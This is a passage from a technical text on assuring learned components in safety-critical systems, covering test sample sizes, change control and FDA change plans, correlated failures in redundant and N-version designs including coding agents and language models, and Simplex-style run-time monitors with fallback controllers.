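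Hoeffding's inequality is also pessimistic, as Pai notes, because it must hold for every possible distribution. The usual normal approximation would require only about 8,200 samples for a true miss rate of 0.124. The sample size grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance to 0.006 would take more than 105,000 samples under Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality is impractical for the component's own budget, because estimating a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 to within 1 in 10,000 would take 380 million approaches, so the tester uses the zero-failure rule there instead.

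### Independent and representative samples

Both calculations assume independent samples. Treating each approach as one trial accounts for the similarity between its images, but separate approaches may also be related. Suppose a team records 15,000 approaches by driving past 300 signs 50 times each. If a sign is faded or partly hidden, all 50 recordings share the problem. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of recordings by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number per sign and r is the correlation between recordings of the same sign. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 15,000 approaches are equivalent to about 2,500 independent ones.

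Salako and Muhammad cite studies in which small departures from independence significantly affected the reliability that an assessor could claim. Recording more signs at more airports is therefore better than recording the same signs more often.

Samples are representative if each kind of input appears as often in the test as it will in service. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. If a team tests the sign detector only on footage of large airports in summer, the measured failure rate applies only to those conditions.

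Even a representative sample contains few examples of rare conditions. If fog affects 1% of approaches, a test of 15,000 includes about 150 in fog. If the component fails on none of those 150, the tester can conclude only that its failure rate in fog is below about 2%, a hundred times the overall limit of 2 in 10,000. The overall result may be sound, but a crew that taxis in fog every morning would learn little from it. To show that the component meets the same limit in fog, the tester needs 15,000 foggy approaches.

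Measuring error rates by scenario, as the National Academies propose, makes this easier because testers can collect far more data in fog than an aircraft would normally encounter. If they know how often each scenario occurs in operation, they can multiply its failure rate by that frequency and add the results to estimate the overall rate. Measuring by scenario also lets engineers require a lower error rate where a failure would do more harm.

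The tester must also know the correct answer in every trial. A reviewer can decide from a recording whether a sign was there. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a system that intervenes is harder to judge. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the reconstruction depends on a model of how other drivers would have behaved.

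The same paper shows why a log should record the type of each failure. In its example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, intervening needlessly twice and failing to intervene twice. Salako and Muhammad find that if the log contains only "four failures", an assessor who tries to be cautious about the missing detail can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Formal verification and coverage

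Formal verification could avoid the sampling problem by proving that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined set. One common technique calculates the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose a neuron outputs 2a − b, or zero if that is negative, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.3 and 0.5. Its output must then be between 0.3 and 0.9. A verifier calculates these ranges layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "sign" stays above the highest possible score for "no sign", the network will detect the sign for every input in the set.

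The ranges widen at each layer because the simple method ignores the connections between neurons, so after many layers they may be too wide to prove anything. A verifier can obtain tighter ranges by treating each neuron's active and inactive states as separate cases, but the number of cases can double with every neuron. *Reluplex*, by Katz and colleagues (2017), proved properties of networks with 300 neurons each, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Those networks receive a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so an engineer can state a meaningful property of them.

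Image networks are much larger, and their useful properties are harder to state. The National Academies reported in 2025 that formal methods can certify robustness to some small, precisely defined changes to an image, such as those that keep the total change in its pixels below a limit. They considered these classes of change highly restrictive and found that the methods do not scale to large, deep networks. A proof that no slight change in brightness will make a network miss the sign in one photograph is useful, but it does not cover other photographs, such as one of a different sign in the rain.

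Larger networks are also far from robust when researchers attack them instead of trying to prove their robustness. The National Academies found that researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70% on RobustBench, a public benchmark of deliberately altered images. The Academies conclude that engineers have to rely on testing.

Coverage measures help testers find gaps in their tests. Researchers proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate, modeled on structural coverage in ordinary software. It is a poor guide to the quality of a test set. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) report in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that test sets generated to raise neuron coverage exposed fewer defects and contained images that were less natural.

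Coverage of the operating domain is easier to interpret. Five kinds of weather, four of lighting, three sign sizes and three states of wear give 180 combinations. A tester can check that each combination appears at least once in the tests or, if 180 is too many, that every pair of conditions does. Either check would show if nobody had tested a worn sign at night, but estimating how often the network misses such signs still takes a large sample.

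### Controlling changes

All of this evidence applies to one version of the component. Configuration management means recording exactly which version of each item a product contains and controlling how those items change. The approved set of versions is called the baseline. When someone proposes a change, engineers carry out an impact analysis by following the trace links to find the requirements, tests and safety arguments it could affect. If the change is approved, the team makes it, repeats the affected tests and records a new baseline.

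For a conventional module, engineers can often show through the analysis that a change has limited effects. For example, a programmer who corrects the text of a warning can show that the voting code is identical to the tested version and doesn't use that text, so the earlier voting tests still apply.

Even so, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the damage it might do. They see no way to gain high confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Evidence gathered before a small code change therefore still applies only if engineers can show that the effects of the change are local.

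Retraining gives them no such boundary, because it usually adjusts weights throughout the network. Suppose the old network missed 8% of the test images and the new one misses 6%. The new one is better on average, but that 6% could consist entirely of signs that the old one found. If those signs are all at one airport, crews there will have lost an alert that used to work. Failure-free approaches flown with the old network are no longer direct evidence about the retrained component.

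The team can still replay the same 15,000 recorded approaches through the new version, as long as the camera and the operating domain haven't changed. But if developers keep studying the failures and retraining until none remain, the recordings have become part of the training process and no longer provide an independent test.

Even without such tuning, choosing the best of several versions requires more data. If a team fixes 20 versions in advance and wants Pai's tolerance to hold for all of them, it must divide δ by 20, which raises the required sample from 26,393 to about 36,800. When each version depends on the results of the last, this correction no longer applies, and the safest course is to keep some recordings unseen until the final test.

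Researchers have looked for ways to reuse some of the evidence gathered before a change. Zhao and colleagues treat a thorough retraining, or a move to another country, as a change from one unknown failure rate to another, and let the assessor state a belief about how the two are related. Salako and Muhammad cite later work that uses the old version's record to argue that the new version is safe, assuming the change was an improvement. If there is a strong reason for that assumption, the old record can shorten the new test. But the test is usually meant to find out whether retraining has made the component better or worse.

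### When the inputs change instead

Drift, a change in the mix of inputs, can push a component's failure rate over budget even if nobody changes the component. Suppose it fails on 1 sign in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 200 in fog. If the airline adds winter routes and fog rises from 1% of approaches to 3%, the overall failure rate rises from about 1.5 in 10,000, which is within budget, to about 2.5 in 10,000, which exceeds it.

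The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that developers train at a university hospital and then install at a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as one that serves military veterans. Errors increase if cases that were rare in training are common at the new hospital.

Counting failures is a slow way to detect drift. A fleet of 100 aircraft making four flights a day each would pass about 800 signs daily. In the fog example, the fleet would go from one missed alert every eight days to one every five, and engineers would need about three months of complete records to distinguish this change from chance. The records may be incomplete, because a distracted crew would not notice that an alert was missing. Engineers can detect the extra fog much sooner by tracking the weather and the contrast of the images, and monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs can help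 with conditions nobody thought to track.

When developers find a new condition, the National Academies expect them to collect training and verification data for it, retrain the network and adapt the rest of the system. A product in a changing environment will therefore need repeated updates, and developers will have to decide how much to retest after each one.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States may have to file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they significantly change a device. This is a heavy burden for makers who want to retrain their software regularly. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which describe changes before they are made. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled device software in December 2024 and reissued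 it in August 2025. The guidance makes recommendations that do not bind manufacturers.

In an invented example of this process, a manufacturer makes software that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and wants to retrain it when hospitals buy new types of scanner.

1. The manufacturer writes a description of the planned modifications. It might propose to retrain the network on images from new scanners, without changing what the software detects or which patients it serves.
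2. It writes a modification protocol, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. The protocol might require the software to find at least 285 of 300 known collapsed lungs on every type of scanner, old and new.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. Better results on a new scanner, for instance, might come at the expense of an old one.
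4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the plan becomes part of the device's authorisation.
5. When a new scanner arrives, the manufacturer follows the protocol. If the retrained software passes, the manufacturer documents the change and can release it without another submission.
6. If the software fails, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change that the plan does not cover, such as detecting pneumonia as well, goes through the ordinary process and may need a new submission.

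The plan moves the regulator's review earlier but doesn't reduce the evidence that each retrained version needs. The protocol also has to limit repeated attempts, because a manufacturer that tests ten inadequate versions on fresh data, each with a 5% chance of passing, has a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A careful protocol would state how many attempts the manufacturer may make, which data it must keep unseen, and how it will check the released version against results from real patients.

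## Redundancy and why copies fail together

A tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure to demonstrate a failure probability of 1 in a million. Redundancy can reduce that number if the redundant parts fail independently. For example, if two such parts each fail in 1 use out of 1,000 and either can do the job alone, both should fail together in only 1 use out of a million, and a tester could support that figure with about 3,000 trials of each part. But parts that share a design, a power supply or a set of training data often fail together, so multiplying their failure probabilities is not valid.

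### Voting among three parts

A spare is easy to use when a part fails visibly, as a pump does when it stops. A faulty computer may keep producing plausible wrong answers, and if two computers disagree, their outputs don't show which one is right. Engineers therefore often install three computers and a voter, which outputs any answer that at least two of the computers give.

Suppose that each computer fails with probability p, independently of the others. The voted system fails if exactly two computers fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

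Pr(failure) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

When each computer's failure probability p is 1 in 1,000, the system fails in about 3 in a million uses, over 300 times less often than a single computer. The benefit is much smaller for unreliable computers. At p = 0.1, the system fails in 2.8% of uses, which is less than four times better than a single computer, and if each computer is wrong more than half the time, voting makes the system less reliable than a single computer. If the voter itself fails once in 100,000 uses, the system's failure probability at p = 1 in 1,000 rises from about 3 to about 13 in a million.

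### The common-cause correction

Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from causes that disable every copy at once, and that the rest strike each copy independently. A duplicated part then fails with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If p is 1 in 1,000 and β is 10%, shared causes make both parts fail once in 10,000 uses, and independent failures coincide less than once in a million. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 uses, about a hundred times as often as it would if all failures were independent. The table gives failures per million uses for parts that each fail 1,000 times per million.

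| Share of failures with a common cause | Two parts, either of which is enough | Three parts with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3 |
| 1% | 11 | 13 |
| 10% | 101 | 102 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a fraction β of a component's failures come from causes shared by all copies, adding copies can reduce the failure rate by at most a factor of 1/β, which is tenfold when β is 10%. Engineers with three copies would do better to separate them, for example by giving each its own power supply, than to buy a fourth. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

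For equipment such as pumps, engineers can estimate β from maintenance records. For systematic failures, β is 1 if identical copies of a program or a fixed neural network receive the same input. Redundancy helps against such failures only if the copies differ.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification without contact. Knight and Leveson describe two early uses. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control traffic around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. Both systems had a safe response when the programs disagreed, so the main danger was that the two programs would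 make the same mistake.

Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985) that separate teams are not enough to make failures independent. Imagine all the programs that different teams might write, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would fail on input x. It measures how difficult that input is. If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

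E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty varies. Independence would give only (E[θ])². Since the variance can't be negative, the programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs and that one program in ten fails on each of the remaining 1%. An average program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in a million. The actual rate is 1% × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This matches the rate for a duplicated part when 10% of its failures have a common cause, even though the teams that wrote the programs never communicated.

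In *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that use different methods. An input then has a difficulty θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B, and the probability that both programs fail is

E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If each method in the example has trouble with a different 1% of inputs, no input causes both to fail.

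This is the argument for forced diversity, in which a project requires its teams to use different algorithms, languages or data sources instead of hoping they will differ by chance. Managers can't tell from the formula which requirements will produce a low covariance. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, found that existing knowledge did not support strong general recommendations.

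### Twenty-seven students and 48 coding agents

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The students wrote 27 versions of a program that examines radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

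Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a trusted reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so a common teacher or course does not explain them.

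In one shared fault, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification, which researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Supporters of N-version programming criticised their experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately.

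Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents that write and run code. They used the original specification and combined 23 language models with three programming languages, which gave 69 attempts. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed and four gave wrong answers in the 200 acceptance tests. The remaining 48 were then tested on a million random inputs. The table compares the results with those of the students. Some of its figures are calculated from the published counts.

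| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version, per million | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures of a single version, per million | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures of three versions with a majority vote, per million | 37 | 131 |

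Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 versions. Voting reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of this improvement comes from one bad version, which accounted for 10,469 of the 48 versions' 18,597 failures, or 56%. Without it, the mean for a single version is 173 per million. The mean for voted groups barely changes, at about 123 per million, because two good versions outvote a bad one. Voting therefore removed less than a third of the failures for the other 47 versions, compared with two-thirds for the full set.

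If the versions had failed independently, the 115 predicted coincident failures would have been spread over 1,128 pairs of versions, or about 0.1 per pair. A group of three versions contains three pairs, so it would have failed about 0.3 times per million inputs. The actual rate was more than 400 times as high.

The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions failing on the same 419 inputs. A voted group of three fails on those inputs if at least two of its members are among those 18, which is true of 5,406 groups. These groups account for almost all the failures left after voting.

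The number of coincident failures can therefore be misleading about how much voting helps. It was ten times the prediction for the students' programs and less than four times the prediction for the agents' programs, but voting helped the students' programs much more. An input on which two versions fail counts the same as one on which 18 fail, although a group of three versions is far more likely to fail on the second.

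Ron and colleagues traced the main shared fault to two of the 15 conditions in the specification, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost on a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that encloses them. The fault appeared in programs written by several agents in Python, Rust and Pascal.

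They treat the shared faults as signs of a weak specification, but the main fault looks like a shortcut in geometry rather than a response to unclear wording. They did find a real ambiguity in two other conditions, where a program could compare either an angle or its complement with a limit, and rounding makes the results differ in very close cases. The geometry fault accounts for 419 of the 429 inputs on which versions failed together, so the ambiguity accounts for at most ten. Eckhardt and Lee's theory fits these results well, since a clear but difficult condition is enough to make separate programs fail together.

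### Mixing models, languages and prompts

The missile program is a single task, whereas *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming problems, with twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, then formed groups of three and five from the rest, with each group's output decided by vote.

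Reliability here means how often a single solution, or a group of solutions that vote, passes every test for a problem. A single solution had an average reliability of 0.88, and a vote among five raised this to 0.91. If the solutions had failed independently, voting would have raised it to roughly 0.95, so the vote achieved a little under half of the possible gain.

| Group | Three versions: reliability | Three versions: share of gain | Five versions: reliability | Five versions: share of gain |
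|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped less, and changing the prompt made little difference. The share of the possible gain is a fairer basis for comparison than reliability. Groups from a single model have the highest reliability in the table only because strong models passed the basic tests more often and so supplied more of these groups.

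The best pairing for diversity was GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97.

Nogueira and colleagues also examined roughly 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Programs that fail on different tests may therefore share a cause, and new inputs could make them fail together. Failures were also more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which is often where a designer most wants an independent check.

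Most of the models were small or already dated by 2026, and programming contests are not safety-critical work. Nogueira and colleagues argue that short, precisely specified problems should favour independence because they lack the ambiguous requirements of real projects. This is plausible, but they do not test it.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Two models can fail on the same question but give different wrong answers, which leaves a voter with no wrong majority to follow. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice tests to measure how often models on two public leaderboards agreed on the same wrong answer. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choice. On the HELM leaderboard they did so 60% of the time, about double the rate expected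 by chance.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising. Two Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, agreed on 97% of their shared errors. But shared features such as the developer explained only between a third and two-thirds of the variation in agreement. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for generated code, where strong models had more distinctive failures than weak ones. Both results can be correct, because the tasks and measures differ. A strong programming model may avoid the crude faults that weak models share. In a multiple-choice test, however, the questions that strong models still miss may be those with a tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key. Engineers can't assume that a better model will be more independent.

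Tempting wrong answers also make it harder to measure how much models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares every answer from five runs of one model with every answer from five runs of another, on difficult science questions. The score is the number of pairs with the same wrong answer divided by the number of pairs with at least one wrong answer. Suppose one model gives wrong answer B in four of its five runs, the other gives B in three, and both are correct in the rest. Of the 25 pairs, 12 match on B and 23 contain an error, so the score is 0.52. The study then compares each score with the score expected from other models' choices, because a high score may reflect the question more than the two models.

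*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 questions from the same test and found six that all four of its models answered wrongly. A GPT model and a Claude model had high average confidence scores on their shared errors, about 0.85 and 0.78, so filtering out low-confidence answers would not have removed those errors. But the two models were both wrong on only 12 questions, too few for their agreement on the same wrong answer to be statistically significant.

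These measurements matter wherever one model checks another, including in layered safeguards for frontier models. If the checker makes the same errors as the model it reviews, its approval adds little evidence that the output is correct.

### Model ensembles and diverse sensors

Machine-learning engineers often train several networks for the same task and combine their answers, which is called an ensemble. For the aircraft sign detector, they might train three networks from different random starting weights. This protects against chance differences in training, such as one network learning a slightly worse boundary than the others. It does not help if all three learned from images in which annotators had left half-hidden signs unlabeled.

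Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, compared the errors of different kinds of model trained on the same data. On small photographs of common objects, two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, made strongly correlated errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other methods. The team trained the models on just 2,000 images and did not try to make them accurate, so some of the apparent diversity may come from crude mistakes that better models would not make. On house-price prediction, the errors of every pair of models were positively correlated.

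Li and colleagues also removed a different input, such as the age of the housing, from each of eight price models. The models' errors remained moderately to strongly correlated because most of the models still relied on location and income. Giving models different inputs therefore helps only if the inputs that differ affect the models' answers.

Several networks can also fail together because they receive the same bad image. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes counting the smallest number of faults that could reach enough voters to decide the result. The method is meant for groups of AI agents that approve changes to computer systems, but it suits cameras equally well. If three networks vote on images from one camera, a dirty lens can mislead all three, so the count is one. Adding a fourth or fifth network to that camera, while still requiring only two votes,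 cannot raise the count. With three separate cameras, it takes two dirty lenses to mislead a majority, although fog alone could still do it. If engineers leave a shared fault such as fog off their list, the count can be too high.

The choices open to the team building the sign detector separate different causes:

| Arrangement | Causes it separates | Causes it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| The same network on two computers | Random hardware failures | The network, its training data, the image |
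| Networks with different starting weights | Accidents of training | Training data, labels, the image |
| Different types of model, same data | Accidents of training and some weaknesses of each type | Training data, labels, the image |
| Networks trained on separately collected and labelled data | Some gaps in the data and some labelling errors | The image, the labelling rules if both teams use the same ones |
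| Camera and lidar | Sensor faults, glare and darkness | Objects hidden from both, dense fog, any training labels they have in common |

Diverse sensors come closest to forced diversity, since darkness makes a scene harder for a camera but has little effect on lidar, which supplies its own light. But they still observe the same scene, so a child behind a parked van may be invisible to both a camera and a lidar mounted side by side. If engineers generate the lidar's training labels from the camera images, the lidar's detector will also learn the camera's omissions.

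deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose that a car's camera, lidar and radar modules vote on each action. They offer no measurements, and one of their examples exposes a problem with majority voting. Four modules identify an object as a harmless plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. They assume that the fifth module is wrong. If it is the only one with a clear view, the vote has discarded the one correct warning.

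A vote doesn't have to follow the majority. Suppose that three independent detectors each miss 1% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes:

| The car brakes if | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| any detector reports an obstacle | 1 in a million | about 3 in 100 |
| at least two do | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| all three do | about 3 in 100 | 1 in a million |

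The right rule depends on the harm each error can cause. Braking when any detector reports an obstacle is safest for the person in the road, but a car that brakes hard for 3% of clear scenes will soon be hit from behind. If 10% of each detector's misses come from a cause common to all three, the car misses about 1 obstacle in 1,000 even under this rule, instead of the 1 in a million expected if the detectors failed independently.

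### Is imperfect diversity worth the cost?

Knight and Leveson warned that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, though they did not conclude that it is useless. They recommended waiting for more evidence before using it where failures could kill people. Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, used their data to defend the technique. Voting among three of the students' programs reduced failures by a factor of 19 on average, a large improvement but far less than if the programs had failed independently. Hatton argued that spending the same money on one excellent version would achieve less, and expected the advantage of diversity to grow as reliability targets became stricter.

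Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, questioned whether the advantage grows. They removed the worst student programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process, and recalculated the benefit of voting. The benefit fell from 19-fold to 7-fold with four programs removed, then rose to 59-fold with ten. By then the voted groups failed only about once per million inputs, so the later figures are based on very few failures.

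Another experiment, which tested 20 programs with simulated sensor failures under six sets of conditions, showed roughly the opposite trend. The improvement from voting ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold and was smallest where the programs were most reliable, at 38 failures per million. If failures had been independent, the improvement there would have been more than 8,000-fold. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that nobody can tell in advance which trend a project will follow, so Hatton's rule is not dependable.

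Hatton's case for voting is strongest for a buyer who can't tell good versions from bad ones. Removing the worst student program lowers the benefit of voting from 19-fold to 11-fold, so a good part of the average benefit is protection against one bad program. This protection is clearer in the coding agents' results, where the worst single version failed 10,469 times and no voted group failed more than 419 times.

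For a long time, the main objection to N-version programming was cost, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, notes that language models have made versions much cheaper and revived interest in the method. They have also made it cheaper to generate many versions, test them and keep only the best. The 200 acceptance tests were too few for that alternative, because a program with the agents' main geometry fault had a 92% chance of passing them all. About 7,200 random tests would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault.

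Extra versions can help with that testing even if only one goes into the product. Testers often lack a trusted reference program, but they can run several versions on the same inputs and examine the disagreements by hand. Eighteen of the agents' programs failed on the 419 difficult inputs and 30 did not, so comparing all 48 would have flagged every one of those inputs. The comparison would miss any fault that all the versions shared.

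Even so, the team can't simply multiply the detectors' failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, where joint failures are too rare to observe. The team therefore has to test the combined system, which takes as many failure-free trials as showing that a single detector meets the same limit.

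## Monitors and fallback controllers around a learned component

Instead of having three detectors vote as equals, engineers can pair a capable component that they cannot verify with a much simpler one that they can, which takes over when the capable one is about to cause harm. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made the case for this in 2001. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* argues that reliability depends most on a simple and reliable core that looks after the critical functions, not on the degree of diversity.

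### Sha's Simplex design

Sha (2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. An untrusted program sorts a list, and a small checker tests whether the result is in order and still contains the original items. If the result fails, BubbleSort, a slow method that engineers can prove correct, sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the untrusted program does, and Sha notes that a person could even do the sorting. Checking the order takes little computation. For 1,000 items it takes 999 comparisons, while BubbleSort may need 499,500.

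A single steering command is harder to check, because it may be harmless in one situation and fatal in another. Sha's Simplex architecture therefore monitors the machine's state, such as its position and speed. It has a complex controller, a simple safety controller, and a decision module that chooses which one controls the machine. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running. Researchers have since used it around neural networks.

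Engineers have to verify the safety controller, the decision module and the switch, but not the complex controller. They must also make sure the parts they verified keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee no longer holds if an operating system fault crashes the safety controller or the decision module. A fallback that shares a computer with the neural network is therefore exposed to faults in that computer.

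Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the fallback's plans during operation, so the fallback doesn't need to be verified in advance. This lets engineers use a fallback that works well but is hard to verify, including another neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that such a design stays safe because the system can always return to the most recent trajectory it found to be safe. The safety proof then depends on the checking software and its model of the machine.

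### Setting the switching boundary

*Certified Control* (2021) defines the safe region as the states within the system's operating limits. The recovery region is the smaller set of states from which the safety controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The decision module has to switch to the safety controller before the machine leaves the recovery region, because a switch at the edge of the safe region may be too late to keep the machine within its limits.

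Suppose that a delivery drone flies towards the edge of its permitted area at speed v, and that its fallback brakes with deceleration a. If the monitor and fallback need t seconds to react, the switching distance is

v · t + v² / (2a) + margin.

For a drone flying at 15 metres per second, with a deceleration of 3 m/s², a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and a margin of 3 metres for position errors, the fallback must take control at least 46.5 metres from the edge. At half that speed, 15.4 metres is enough. At the higher speed, a drone 30 metres from the edge has broken no rule, but it will cross even if the fallback brakes immediately.

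The boundary also depends on the deceleration the fallback can achieve. If a tailwind reduced it to 2 m/s², a drone that switched at 46.5 metres would overshoot the edge by about 16 metres, even though the monitor, switch and fallback all worked as built.

Aircraft move in too many ways for such a short formula. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead have the computer simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. Let x(t) be the predicted state t seconds into the manoeuvre. The function h is zero or positive while the aircraft respects its limits, and h_b is zero or positive when the aircraft is in a condition that the fallback can maintain indefinitely, such as level flight. The remaining margin is

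min { h_b(x(T)), the lowest value of h(x(t)) for t from 0 to T }.

If this is zero or positive, the aircraft can start the manoeuvre now, stay within its limits throughout and reach the stable condition within T seconds. The calculation relies on an accurate model of the aircraft.

The system needs a separate rule for returning control to the network. If the drone handed control back as soon as it was 46.6 metres from the edge, the network might steer it back towards the edge and trigger another switch almost at once. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering. They can reduce it by returning control only when the drone is, for instance, 60 metres from the edge and moving slowly. If the network still steers the same way, the drone will repeat the whole cycle more slowly, so the designers also need to decide how many attempts to allow before the fallback lands the drone.

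### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269, applies this design to aircraft under the name run-time assurance. It offers an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers show before use that a function was built with the required rigour. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues written while the 2021 edition was still a draft, explains the thinking behind that edition.

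The network or other unassured part is called the complex function. Developers surround it with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and an input manager that checks incoming data. The monitor may track the complex function's output, the behaviour of the whole aircraft, or both.

The draft requires these surrounding parts to have the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If the network performs a level A function, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet level A. AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) includes a similar rule in the published scope, where the safety assessment determines the level. The design lets developers apply the same rigour to parts that they can understand and test.

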